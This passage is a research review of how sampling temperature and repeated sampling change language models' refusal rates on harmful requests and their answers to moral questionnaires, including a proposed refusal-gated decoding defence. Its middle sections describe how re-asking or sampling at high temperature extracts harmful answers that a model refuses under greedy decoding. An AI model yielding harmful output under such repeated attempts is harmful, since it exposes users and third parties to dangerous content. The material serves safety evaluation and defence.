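None of the differences exceeds 5 points, and they go in both directions. Even the largest, Vicuna's, is doubtful, because another table in the same work lists Vicuna's base rate as 35%, which would reduce the difference to 2 points.

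In all six language models, the average rate at T = 0.7 is slightly further from 50% than the greedy average. This can happen even if sampling moves each prompt's rate towards 50%, as the two-outcome model predicts. For example, a model may refuse most instructions firmly but be only slightly more likely to comply than refuse on the rest. Sampling can then turn more compliant answers into refusals than refusals into compliant answers. The differences are too small to establish that this is the cause.

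These results suggest that choosing between T = 0 and T = 0.7 makes little difference to a model's overall compliance rate. Changing the prompt had much larger effects on the same instructions. This table shows how many percentage points each change added to the compliance rates of the three models, out of six, that were included in all of the relevant tests.

| Change | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 7B |
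|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding instead of T = 0.7 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Request written as a question | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Request written in slang | +5 | +9 | −4 |
| Request written in technical terms | +10 | +10 | +17 |
| Request translated into French | +5 | +8 | +8 |
| Request supported by a logical argument | +38 | +43 | +67 |
| System prompt that emphasises safety | −13 | −16 | −8 |

Adding an argument does more than reword the request, because it gives the model a reason to comply. Using technical terms leaves the request mostly unchanged, but it still affected the compliance rate several times as much as the change in decoding did. Turning the request into a question had about as little effect on these three models as temperature did, although it lowered compliance by 13 points in Mistral 7B. The choice of model mattered most, with compliance ranging from below 10% to above 90% across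 the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested.

### Larger and commercial models

Few published temperature sweeps cover larger or commercial models. Larsen's largest model has 12 billion parameters, and he notes that bigger or closed models may behave differently. The greedy comparison by Xie and colleagues includes models as large as Llama 3 70B but covers only two settings. Researchers cannot always choose a commercial model's temperature. For example, Xie and colleagues had to test o1-preview and o1-mini at T = 1 because OpenAI's interface fixed the value.

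In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o (launched in May 2024), and three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3N E4B. He took about 90 prompts from a publicly available safety test, five from each of 18 risk categories. He drew up to 100 responses per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8, but used equal numbers of responses when comparing temperatures.

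The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma stayed roughly level, with changes that were small relative to their margins of error. GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8.

Most of this fall came from a drop in gibberish, which Broadwater counted as a failure because a response passed only if the judge labelled it both safe and coherent. At T = 0, gibberish made up 6.1 points of GPT-OSS-20B's 7.8% failure rate, and harmful answers and other non-refusals made up the remaining 1.7 points. Even if those 1.7 points had disappeared entirely at T = 0.8, the drop in gibberish would still account for at least 3 points of the fall.

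Broadwater also ran a preliminary test on Gemma 3N with a different set of prompts. The model's failure rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. On the main set of prompts, the same model failed 19.5% of the time at T = 0. Changing the prompts therefore changed the measured rate by about 14 points, compared with about 2 points for raising the temperature from 0 to 1.

There is evidence that GPT-4o's average over about 90 prompts stays stable up to T = 0.8. This may not hold for newer commercial models, which may have had different safety training and often reason before they answer.

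### From one sample to ten thousand

Many safety tests draw a single response to each request. Larsen checked how often this gives a misleading verdict by comparing random subsets of Llama 3.1 8B's responses with the majority label of all five responses at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Match with one response | Match with three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
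| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

At T = 1, a single response has a label other than the most common one for about one request in ten. The single-response figures are equivalent to the average stability index, because the chance that a random response has the most common label is that label's share of the responses. Llama 70B assigned the labels here, so the values differ slightly from averages based on Claude's labels.

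The comparison also somewhat overstates agreement, because the majority label comes from the same five responses that Larsen sampled. When he used the majority label from all 20 responses across all temperatures, one response matched it 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95.1% and ten matched it 97.8%. He recommends at least three responses per request, and more when the temperature is high or the decision is important.

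These errors about individual requests partly cancel out in an average, because a single run may include an unusual refusal of one request and an unusual compliant answer to another. This helps explain how the three runs by Xie and colleagues could give such similar compliance rates even if many individual verdicts changed. One response per request may be enough to compare two models' averages, but it is a poor way to find out which requests a model will reliably refuse.

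Someone who wants a harmful answer can exploit the inconsistency by asking again. In 454 of Larsen's 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied in at least one of the 20 responses. Among these, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant answer was two. The median leaves out most requests with very low compliance rates, because 20 responses to such a request will usually include no compliant answer.

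Temperature can also seem to have a much larger effect than it does if a test counts a request as successful when any of many attempts produces a harmful answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2023 report by Huang and colleagues that changing decoding settings alone sharply raised harmful output in open models of that time. In a new run on two Llama 2 chat models with 100 requests, the average chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% at almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among 49 rose with temperature.

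Chouldechova and colleagues found that many requests became less likely to succeed as temperature increased, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. If one request's success rate falls from 100% to 98% and another's rises from 0% to 2%, their average stays at 50%. Over 49 attempts, though, the first is still almost certain to produce at least one harmful answer, and the second now has a 63% chance of doing so. The expected number of requests that succeed at least once therefore rises from 1 to about 1.6 out of 2, even though the average success rate per attempt is unchanged.

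In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests and compared one greedy answer to each request with 10,000 samples at T = 1. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 16.6% to 99.5%.

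The experiment changes the temperature and the number of answers together, so the increase is not an effect of temperature alone. The average rate of harmful answers could also be very low, since a request with only about a 0.007% chance of a harmful answer per sample has an even chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples. Still, testing one greedy answer per request did not reveal the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which both scored 1.6%.

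With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, a request that never produces harm still has a 63% chance of being counted. Angell and colleagues used the same judge for all five models, and Olmo's total was only 17.9%. If the judge made mistakes at the same rate for every model, those mistakes could therefore explain no more than about 17.9% of the requests. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's 74.0% would be real harmful answers unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's text than on Olmo's.

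## Tests of harmful requests at temperatures above 1

Between T = 0 and T = 1, temperature changed a minority of verdicts and left most average compliance rates roughly unchanged. Under the two-outcome model, even firm refusals should begin to fail above T = 1. Testing this requires output that is still readable at those temperatures.

### Why anyone samples above T = 1

A flatter distribution gives more varied text, which is useful when someone wants ten different story openings. Some reasoning systems also use this variety when they sample many solutions to a problem and keep the most common answer.

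Temperatures above 1 can make replies less coherent. La Rosa raised the temperature of 13 open models from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation. Six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of ten-option questions, while the other seven lost at most 10. In those six models, many more replies ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but complete but wrong answers did not become more common.

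Truncation recovers most of this loss. In the four fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation at T = 1.3, the best method brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes a newer method that reportedly works even at T = 10, where its responses won 52.8% of comparisons with responses from greedy decoding.

Truncation makes high temperatures usable, but researchers disagree about how much the newer methods improve on older ones. Nguyen and colleagues report that human raters preferred min-p to top-p, especially at high temperatures. However, La Rosa cites a reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues in which min-p did no better than other methods when all were tuned equally.

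### How many refusals survive

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts: 200 from JailbreakBench, 450 from XSTest (which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous) and 2,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak. According to the datasets' labels, a model should refuse 1,300 of these and answer 1,350. With reasoning off, each model gave one greedy response per prompt, then ten sampled responses at each of temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2.

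The main measure is how many of the refusals given under greedy decoding remain refusals under sampling. Judge models label gibberish unreliably, so the researchers used a separate detector to flag it and counted it as a lost refusal. To check the panel of three judge models, three of the researchers labelled 50 coherent responses. The panel matched their majority verdict on 45. It labelled the other five as refusals when the human majority did not, so it may slightly overstate how many refusals remain.

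The middle columns of this table show each model's average results over the three datasets. The last two columns show the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | Refusals kept, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Any non-refusal in ten, T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 92.8% | 91.5% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
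| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 94.6% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95.2% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 97.9% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 15.6% |

Of the requests they refused under greedy decoding, models still refused an average of 96.8% at T = 1, 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2. About 3 of the 8 percentage points lost at T = 2 were already lost at T = 1, a common default. At T = 2, results for individual models and datasets ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma 4 12B on JailbreakBench.

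Nearly all of Llama's refusals remain at T = 1 and most of the decline occurs at higher temperatures, which matches the firm refusals in the two-outcome model. More than half of Qwen2.5-7B's decline in refusals had already occurred by T = 1, which suggests that a larger share of its refusals are borderline.

The models used different truncation settings, which complicates this comparison. The two smaller Qwen models used top-p at 0.8, while Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma models used 0.95. Llama used p-less sampling, which sets its own cut-off at each step. In the two-outcome example, a firm refusal has a probability of 88.1% at T = 2. If the software applies temperature first, top-p at 0.8 then keeps only "Sorry", so the model always refuses. At 0.95 it also keeps "Sure", and the probability of compliance stays at 11.9%. Howard and colleagues did not vary truncation within a model, so part of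 the difference between models may come from these settings. However, the three Gemma models shared the same settings and still differed, keeping between 88.3% and 96.5% of their refusals.

The average refusal rate changed less than these losses alone would have changed it, because sampling also produces new refusals. Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts under greedy decoding. At T = 2, an average run kept about 943 of those refusals and added about 41 on prompts that the model had not refused under greedy decoding. Its refusal rate therefore fell only from 78.4% to 75.7%.

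Across all seven models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 83.2% to 79.7%. Some of this fall occurred because models produced gibberish instead of refusing. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest drop, from 88.6% to 80.0%, but the share of harmless prompts that it answered coherently also fell, from 90.9% to 83.2%. If the model had only become more compliant, that share should have risen.

Repeated attempts make the effect look much larger. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at T = 2, and 83% of the requests drew at least one answer that the judge labelled harmful. The earlier study reported 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods, also with about 50 attempts, but it used a different judge.

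There are two reasons to be cautious about the 83%. Many of the 160 requests were not harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, and one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The judge also came from earlier researchers, who had seen it label replies made up only of special tokens as harmful, so it could have wrongly counted some gibberish at T = 2 as successes.

### Non-refusals that do no harm

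A non-refusal can be harmless. Howard and colleagues told their human labellers to count a response as a non-refusal if it attempted the request, even with warnings, or said that the request was impossible. Also, 943 of the 8,512 greedy refusals (11%) were responses to prompts that the datasets class as harmless, and replacing one of those refusals with a non-refusal can be an improvement.

When a model had answered a prompt harmlessly under greedy decoding, sampling at T = 2 seldom produced a harmful response. The judges labelled between 0.72% (Qwen3.5-9B) and 1.40% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the sampled responses to these prompts as harmful.

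That result covers different prompts, so it does not show how often a lost refusal leads to harmful output. The 31 prompts whose greedy responses opened as if complying but were refusals give a rough indication. Of 310 samples drawn for these prompts at T = 2, 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful. Even if all the harmful samples were coherent non-refusals, they would make up less than a third of that group. These prompts are too few and too unusual to support a general estimate.

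### Refusal features in the first few tokens

Howard and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study what temperature changes inside Qwen2.5-7B. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity down into many features, each of which tends to be active in a particular kind of context. The researchers looked for features that were more active when the model was about to refuse, then tracked two of them over the first four tokens of responses to 100 harmful prompts.

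At T = 1, the first feature was active at 32.7% of these token positions and the second at 48.7%. These figures fell to 28.9% and 41.4% at T = 2, and to 26.3% and 35.5% at T = 3. Activity in a wider set of refusal features fell by a median of 3.9 points between T = 1 and T = 2. Activity rose by 0.3 points in control features that had been about equally active in the training examples, so higher temperature did not reduce activity in all features.

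The drop came from samples that departed from the greedy wording. In samples at T = 2 that repeated the first four greedy tokens, the features were as active as under greedy decoding. In samples that opened with a recognised refusal in different words, the second feature was active at 26.3% of positions, compared with 56.1% for samples that kept the greedy wording.

This does not establish that weaker features cause refusals to fail. The second feature responds to refusal-style wording, so it would be less active with less of that wording, even if the model still treated the request as harmful. The evidence also comes from a single model.

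### A greedy check before sampling

Since greedy decoding keeps the refusals that sampling loses, an obvious remedy is to write a full greedy response first and sample only if it isn't a refusal. This nearly doubles the time for every request that the model does answer. The method that Howard and colleagues propose, refusal-gated decoding, usually needs only the first few greedy tokens:

1. The software generates a greedy response one token at a time. This trial response is called the probe.
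2. After each token, it compares the probe with a list of known refusal openings for that model. A probe that reads "I" stays compatible, because it could still become "I'm sorry".
3. If the probe no longer matches the start of any opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new response from the original prompt at the high temperature.
4. If the probe matches a known opening, the software finishes the greedy response and returns it as the refusal.

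The probe depends only on the prompt, and the software never uses it as the start of the sampled response. Every prompt that passes the check therefore gets the same distribution of responses as under ordinary sampling. The software reuses its stored computations for the prompt, so the extra work on an answered request averages 1.4 to 3.1 tokens.

The list combines openings from JailbreakBench, others written by hand, and 2 to 20 learned for each model. To learn the last group, the researchers generated responses to separate harmful and harmless prompts and had a judge label them. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the responses that began with it were refusals. An opening such as "I can help" fails this test even though a few refusals begin that way.

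At T = 2, the method raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%. Median response time for answered prompts rose by 2.2–4.3%.

Most of the remaining failures involve refusals with unfamiliar wording. The check released 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals to ordinary sampling, often because they opened by changing the subject or criticising the request. About a fifth of these became non-refusals, so the model lost 4.3% of its refusals overall. Llama's refusals are more uniform in wording, and the check released only 2.5% of them. About 40% of those became non-refusals, for an overall loss of 1.1%.

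A second version adds a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity after the prompt and skips the probe when the outcome seems clear. It preserved refusals about as well and added at most 0.5% to the response time, though for six of the seven models this figure excludes the classifier's running time.

### Comparison with classifiers that screen prompts

Another approach uses a classifier to check the prompt instead of the response, sending suspicious prompts to greedy decoding and all others to ordinary sampling. Howard and colleagues tested three classifiers: LlamaGuard-4 and Shieldstral, which are separate models, and TPC, which uses the internal activity of the model being protected. The third column shows how many of the JailbreakBench prompts that a model did not refuse still went to ordinary sampling.

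| Method | Refusals kept at T = 2, average | Non-refused prompts still sampled | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 91.9% | 100% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 95.3% | 86–94% | 4.5–18.7% |
| Shieldstral | 97.5% | 47–60% | 1.1–3.1% |
| TPC | 97.3% | 23–39% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Full greedy response first | 98.3% | 99–100% | 93–99% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 98.3% | 99–100% | 2.2–4.3% |

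Shieldstral and TPC kept nearly as many refusals and were usually faster, but they sent many prompts to greedy decoding that the model would have answered anyway. The model still answers those prompts, so the main drawback is less varied answers. Unnecessary greedy decoding was most common on JailbreakBench because it pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. On WildJailbreak, Shieldstral left 81% to 92% of non-refused prompts to ordinary sampling.

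The comparison favours refusal-gated decoding because it treats the model's greedy decision as the right one, whereas prompt classifiers predict whether a request is harmful. A company that cares more about stopping harm than about keeping answers varied could reasonably prefer a classifier, which can also block prompts.

### Limits of the evidence and the remedy

All responses stopped at 128 tokens, so the study would miss an answer that became harmful, or a refusal that came, after that point. The seven models are all open, have at most 27 billion parameters and ran without reasoning. With reasoning on, a greedy probe might have to generate hundreds of tokens before reaching the start of a refusal. The prompts were plain requests rather than attacks designed to get past a refusal.

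The remedy only works where the operator controls the software. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the check out.

Refusal-gated decoding also preserves the mistakes the model makes under greedy decoding. Llama refused only 73.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts under greedy decoding and 75.7% under refusal-gated decoding at T = 2. SafeDecoding, an older method that uses a safety-trained model to steer the first two tokens, reached 93.4%. However, Llama answered only 70.9% of the harmless prompts under SafeDecoding, compared with 91.9% under refusal-gated decoding.

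With the check, models also answered between 0.2 and 8.1 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than under ordinary sampling, depending on the model and dataset. If a model refuses a harmless prompt under greedy decoding, the check returns that refusal every time, whereas ordinary sampling would sometimes give an answer. Even when a harmless prompt passes the check, the model can still refuse it by chance.

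## Moral questionnaires and dilemmas at different temperatures

People disagree about many moral questions, so researchers measure how far a model's average answer moves when a setting changes and how often the model contradicts itself. Many of their questions call for a single digit or word, so the softmax formula applies almost directly to the answer.

### Fourteen models in the role of a teacher

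Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, asked 14 language models to play a teacher and repeated every test at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Seven of the models reason before they answer, among them DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, and seven do not. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B counts twice because the researchers ran it in both modes. There were three tests:

- **Personality.** Each model rated how well 138 descriptions fitted it, on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty came from HEXACO-60, a standard inventory of six traits such as emotionality and honesty-humility, and 78 from a scale of 13 traits that matter in teaching.
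- **Dilemmas.** Each model read 88 school dilemmas in English and in Chinese and explained in its own words what it would do. In some, for example, a teacher's loyalty to a colleague conflicts with the school's norms.
- **Flawed roles.** A prompt told the model to play a teacher who was incompetent, offensive, lazy or willing to grant improper requests, and then gave it a student's remark to answer. Five role descriptions for each of the four flaws, combined with five remarks, made 100 prompts.

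Nine raters, all with or studying for a doctorate in a field such as educational ethics, labelled the answers to the dilemmas and the replies to students. The majority label counted. For the dilemmas they used the three levels of moral reasoning described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Pre-conventional reasoning is about punishment or personal gain, conventional reasoning is about approval, rules and order, and post-conventional reasoning is about fairness and principles that can override a rule. A model's moral stage score is

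`MSS = 1 × P_1 + 2 × P_2 + 3 × P_3`

where P_1, P_2 and P_3 are the shares of its answers at each level. A model that reasons conventionally in a quarter of the dilemmas and post-conventionally in the rest scores 2.75. The score depends on the reasons a model gives, not on what it decides. If a model reported a colleague at T = 0 and protected the same colleague at T = 1, with principled reasons both times, its score would not change.

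Jiang and colleagues conclude that temperature had little effect on personality or moral stage, and the averages support this. Across the five temperatures, the average HEXACO score changed by at most 0.20 points for 12 of the 14 models, and by 0.44 for DeepSeek-R1 and Baichuan2-7B. By comparison, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models were 1.50 points apart at T = 0. On the teaching scale, 12 of the 14 averages changed by at most 0.13 points.

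Scores for single traits sometimes moved much further. On the teaching scale, GLM-Z1-9B, a small reasoning model, scored 2.67 for extroversion and humour at temperatures up to 0.5 but 4.83 at T = 1. Baichuan2-7B's honesty-humility score fell from 4.00 at T = 0 to 2.25 at T = 0.75, then rose to 3.90 at T = 1. This looks more like noise than an effect of temperature.

### Why the personality scores could hardly move

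The researchers asked for each rating ten times and kept the most common answer. This makes the score stable but hides most of temperature's effect.

Suppose a model at T = 1 would rate a description 5 with a probability of 60% and 4 with a probability of 40%. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are 69% and 31%, and under greedy decoding the model always picks 5. The model becomes much less consistent as the temperature rises, but 5 remains the most likely to be the most frequent answer in ten draws, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. A stable score is therefore expected for a model that replies with only a number, and is weak evidence of how often single answers change.

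Jiang and colleagues further restricted the answers by truncating sampling at top-p = 0.7 in every test, which kept many answers from varying as they would under full sampling. If only two ratings are plausible and the first has a probability above 70%, the software removes the second before the draw. At T = 1, the second rating remains only if its logit is within about 0.85 of the first's. At T = 0.5, it has to be within about 0.42, provided the software applies temperature before top-p.

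The differences between models fit this account. HEXACO scores changed by at most 0.08 points for six of the seven non-reasoning models, and by 0.05 to 0.44 points for the reasoning models. When a model reasons before answering, the software also samples the reasoning, so a higher temperature can change which rating is most probable at the end.

### Temperature compared with language and reasoning

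According to Jiang and colleagues, the language of the test and the model's reasoning mode mattered far more than temperature. For the dilemmas, this is true of only some models.

| Model | Largest difference in stage score between temperatures, English | Change from English to Chinese, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.03 | +0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | +0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.10 | −0.02 |
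| GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 0.06 | +0.09 |

Five models gained between 0.85 and 0.95 points when the dilemmas were in Chinese. The other nine changed by at most 0.13, about as much as some models changed with temperature. The five had scored almost exactly 2.00 in English at every temperature, so the raters had labelled nearly all their answers conventional. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B are in this group, but Qwen2.5-32B, which is between them in size, scored 2.74. It is unclear why the five scored this way. They may handle English differently, or the raters may have treated their answers differently.

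The evidence on reasoning is weaker. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-235B's score in English from 2.68 to 2.81, but the scores without reasoning look doubtful. At T = 0 they are identical in English and Chinese for all five categories of dilemma, and the Chinese scores do not change at any temperature. GLM-Z1-9B has exactly the same five Chinese scores at the three middle temperatures. A copying error is more likely than such a coincidence, and it could affect the baseline for the comparison.

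Jiang and colleagues also report that reasoning models scored higher than the others, with p = 0.018 on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups. The same test on the seven scores in each group at T = 0 gives a p-value of about 0.3. The group averages they report are closer to the averages over all five temperatures than to those at T = 0, so they may have counted each model five times, although five scores from the same model are not independent evidence.

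### Harmful replies in a flawed role

The raters counted a reply to a student as harmful if it taught something false, insulted or neglected the student, or went along with an improper request such as leaking exam answers. They almost always agreed (kappa 0.99). Most of these harms are much milder than those in tests where users ask for help with weapons. The prompt had also asked the model to play a bad teacher.

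The rate of harmful replies differed widely between models. At T = 0, Baichuan2-7B gave harmful replies to 13% of the prompts and DeepSeek-R1 to 92%. Temperature had a smaller, inconsistent effect. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the rate fell from 92% to 87% for DeepSeek-R1, from 46% to 45% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 22% to 17% for Qwen2.5-7B, but rose from 36% to about 40% for Qwen2.5-72B. Baichuan2-7B's rates at the five temperatures were 13%, 21%, 12%, 15% and 11%.

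Jiang and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures can suppress harmful replies. The two-outcome model predicts this effect when a harmful reply is the most probable one, as it seems to be for DeepSeek-R1, but not when a language model firmly resists the role.

The claim about reasoning holds up well here. At T = 0, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-235B's harmful rate from 68% to 89%. Most of the increase came from improper requests, which the model never granted with reasoning off and granted 56% of the time with it on. Averaged over the five temperatures, the harmful rate was 69% with reasoning off and 87% with it on. Reasoning may make the model better at staying in its role, including a harmful one. This result comes from one model and does not carry over to requests without a role.

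The claim about language has no support for harmful replies, because the researchers ran that test only in English.

### What one reply per prompt can rule out

For the dilemmas and the flawed roles, each model gave one reply per prompt at each temperature. This design can reveal a large effect of temperature, but it cannot show that there is no effect.

Suppose a model always chooses one option in a dilemma at T = 0, but chooses the other option 20% of the time at T = 1. A single reply at T = 1 would miss the difference in 80% of cases, while a set of ten replies would miss it in only 11%. A different answer doesn't prove that temperature caused the change either, since a second reply at the same temperature might also have differed. Researchers need repeated replies at each setting to separate the effect of temperature from ordinary variation.

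Using many prompts makes the estimate of the average harmful rate more precise. The harmful rate of R1-Distill-8B, a small reasoning model, fell from 55% at T = 0 to 46% at T = 0.75. With 100 independent replies at each temperature, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 23-point fall to a 5-point rise. To detect a 5-point difference reliably when rates are near 50%, a study would need roughly 1,600 independent replies at each temperature. The margin is smaller if most prompts always lead to the same outcome, but a study can only establish that by sampling several replies to each prompt.

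An average can also stay the same while answers to individual prompts change. GPT-4.1's stage score in English fell from 2.75 at T = 0 to 2.64 at T = 1, a net change of ten dilemmas from post-conventional to conventional. The score would be the same whether 10 answers had moved down a level or 15 had moved down and 5 up. One answer per dilemma is also too few to tell how many would have changed in a second run at T = 1.

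### Moral ratings calculated from logits

Researchers can avoid the sampling problem if they can see the model's probabilities. Costa and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions on topics such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A model rated each question from 0 to 5 while playing one of 100 personas, such as someone with a particular job or set of interests. It had to give the rating before its explanation, so the first token contained the whole rating.

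For five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions), the researchers obtained the log-probabilities of the possible ratings and used them to calculate the exact distribution at any temperature. OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, so the researchers gave any missing digit the lowest probability on that list. Using a probability of almost zero instead had a negligible effect on the results. They also sampled 50 answers per question and persona from the smallest model in each series at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the samples agreed well with the calculated distributions.

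The study separates two quantities. Robustness is about consistency when the same persona answers the same question again:

`R = 1/(average standard deviation of repeated ratings)`

Susceptibility measures how much personas shift the ratings. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings for each question, then averaged it over the questions. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1.3, robustness fell rapidly as temperature rose, while susceptibility changed only moderately.

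For example, the logit for a rating of 4 might be 2 higher than the logit for a rating of 3 under one persona and 2 lower under another.

| T | Standard deviation of repeated ratings | Robustness | Difference between the personas' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.036 | 28.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 7.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 3.1 | 0.76 |
| 1.3 | 0.381 | 2.6 | 0.65 |

At T = 0.3, each persona gives its less likely rating about once in 800 answers. Repeated ratings are therefore almost identical, and a few more exceptions increase their standard deviation many times over but barely change their average. Over the whole temperature range, robustness falls by a factor of more than ten, while the difference between the personas shrinks by about a third.

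The five models kept the same robustness ranking from T = 0.3 to T = 1.3. This would follow if the models differed mainly in the size of their logit gaps. If one model's gaps were all twice as large as another's, it would be as consistent at T = 1 as the other was at T = 0.5, and more consistent whenever both ran at the same temperature.

The ranking could change if the gaps were distributed differently. Suppose that for one model, two adjacent ratings are equally likely on one question in ten and the gap is 6 on the others, while a second model has a gap of 2 on every question. At T = 0.3, the first model has the higher average standard deviation (0.050 against 0.036), because the two ratings remain equally likely on that tenth of the questions. At T = 1, the second model's is higher (0.324 against 0.095). The stable ranking found in these five models from one company may therefore not hold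 for other models.

The main comparison covers 15 models from six companies, all at T = 0.1. Robustness varied about 33-fold, from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average standard deviation was about 0.31 rating points for DeepSeek V3 and 0.01 for Claude. Models from the same company clearly clustered together, which Costa and colleagues attribute to differences in training after the initial stage. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04.

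Adding a persona to the prompt could change the average rating substantially. With no persona, the 15 models rated questions about authority 2.55 on average. One persona raised this to 4.58 and another lowered it to 1.64. The first persona had an even larger effect on questions about purity, raising the average from 1.95 to 4.40. The researchers picked these personas because their effects were large, so most personas probably shift the ratings less.

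### Yes-or-no answers to opposite questions

Changing "approve" to "oppose" in a question about a moral dilemma should reverse a model's answer, but some models say "no" to both versions. Huang (2026) studied this yes-no bias in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, giving 20 moral dilemmas to ten commercial models in 23 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning, and collecting about 1.35 million answers, all at T = 1.

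A model that answers "no" to two opposite wordings of a question might favour the word "no", favour the position where that option appears, or tend to reject whatever is proposed. Huang varied the question, the order of the options and the labels separately to tell these apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest bias. With "yes" printed first, it endorsed the same course of action 91 percentage points more often when doing so required answering "no" than when it required answering "yes". The word accounted for 70 of those points and its position for 21.

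OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased, with a difference of only 8 points, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points when letters replaced "yes" and "no". That preference shrank to between 7 and 13 points, too little to distinguish from zero, when Huang reversed the question by rewriting all of it instead of changing one verb.

To explain why the bias appears in some dilemmas and not in others, Huang fitted this formula:

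`P(endorse) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))`

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 to +1, which Huang measured separately with numerical ratings. The term m is the effect of the question's form, added in one version of the question and subtracted in the other. The term s is how gradually the answer changes from rejection to endorsement as the stance changes, so a low s means the model answers decisively.

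In this formula, s acts much like the softmax temperature, but Huang shows that the two differ. Every configuration ran at T = 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In a check with open models, whose logits are visible, the temperature that best fitted the answers was about 1, as expected from the softmax. One of these models had an s of 0.27 to 0.30, which roughly halved when the model reasoned first.

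The formula also implies how temperature would affect the bias when a model answers in one word without reasoning. The softmax divides the log-odds by T, so s becomes s × T and m stays the same. Temperature therefore changes how much the bias shows in the answers but doesn't remove it. The table shows the gap in endorsement between the two versions of a question, in percentage points, when m and s are both 0.1.

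| Model's stance | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (θ = 0) | 100 | 76 | 46 | 24 |
| Clearly in favour (θ = 0.5) | 0 | 0.03 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

Huang's formula predicts that greedy decoding maximises the bias on an undecided dilemma. The model would give the same answer whenever the question is repeated, but the opposite moral verdict whenever it is reversed. A tester who lowered the temperature to get more reliable moral answers would see perfect consistency and could miss the contradiction. Huang did not test this prediction by running his main set of models at other temperatures.

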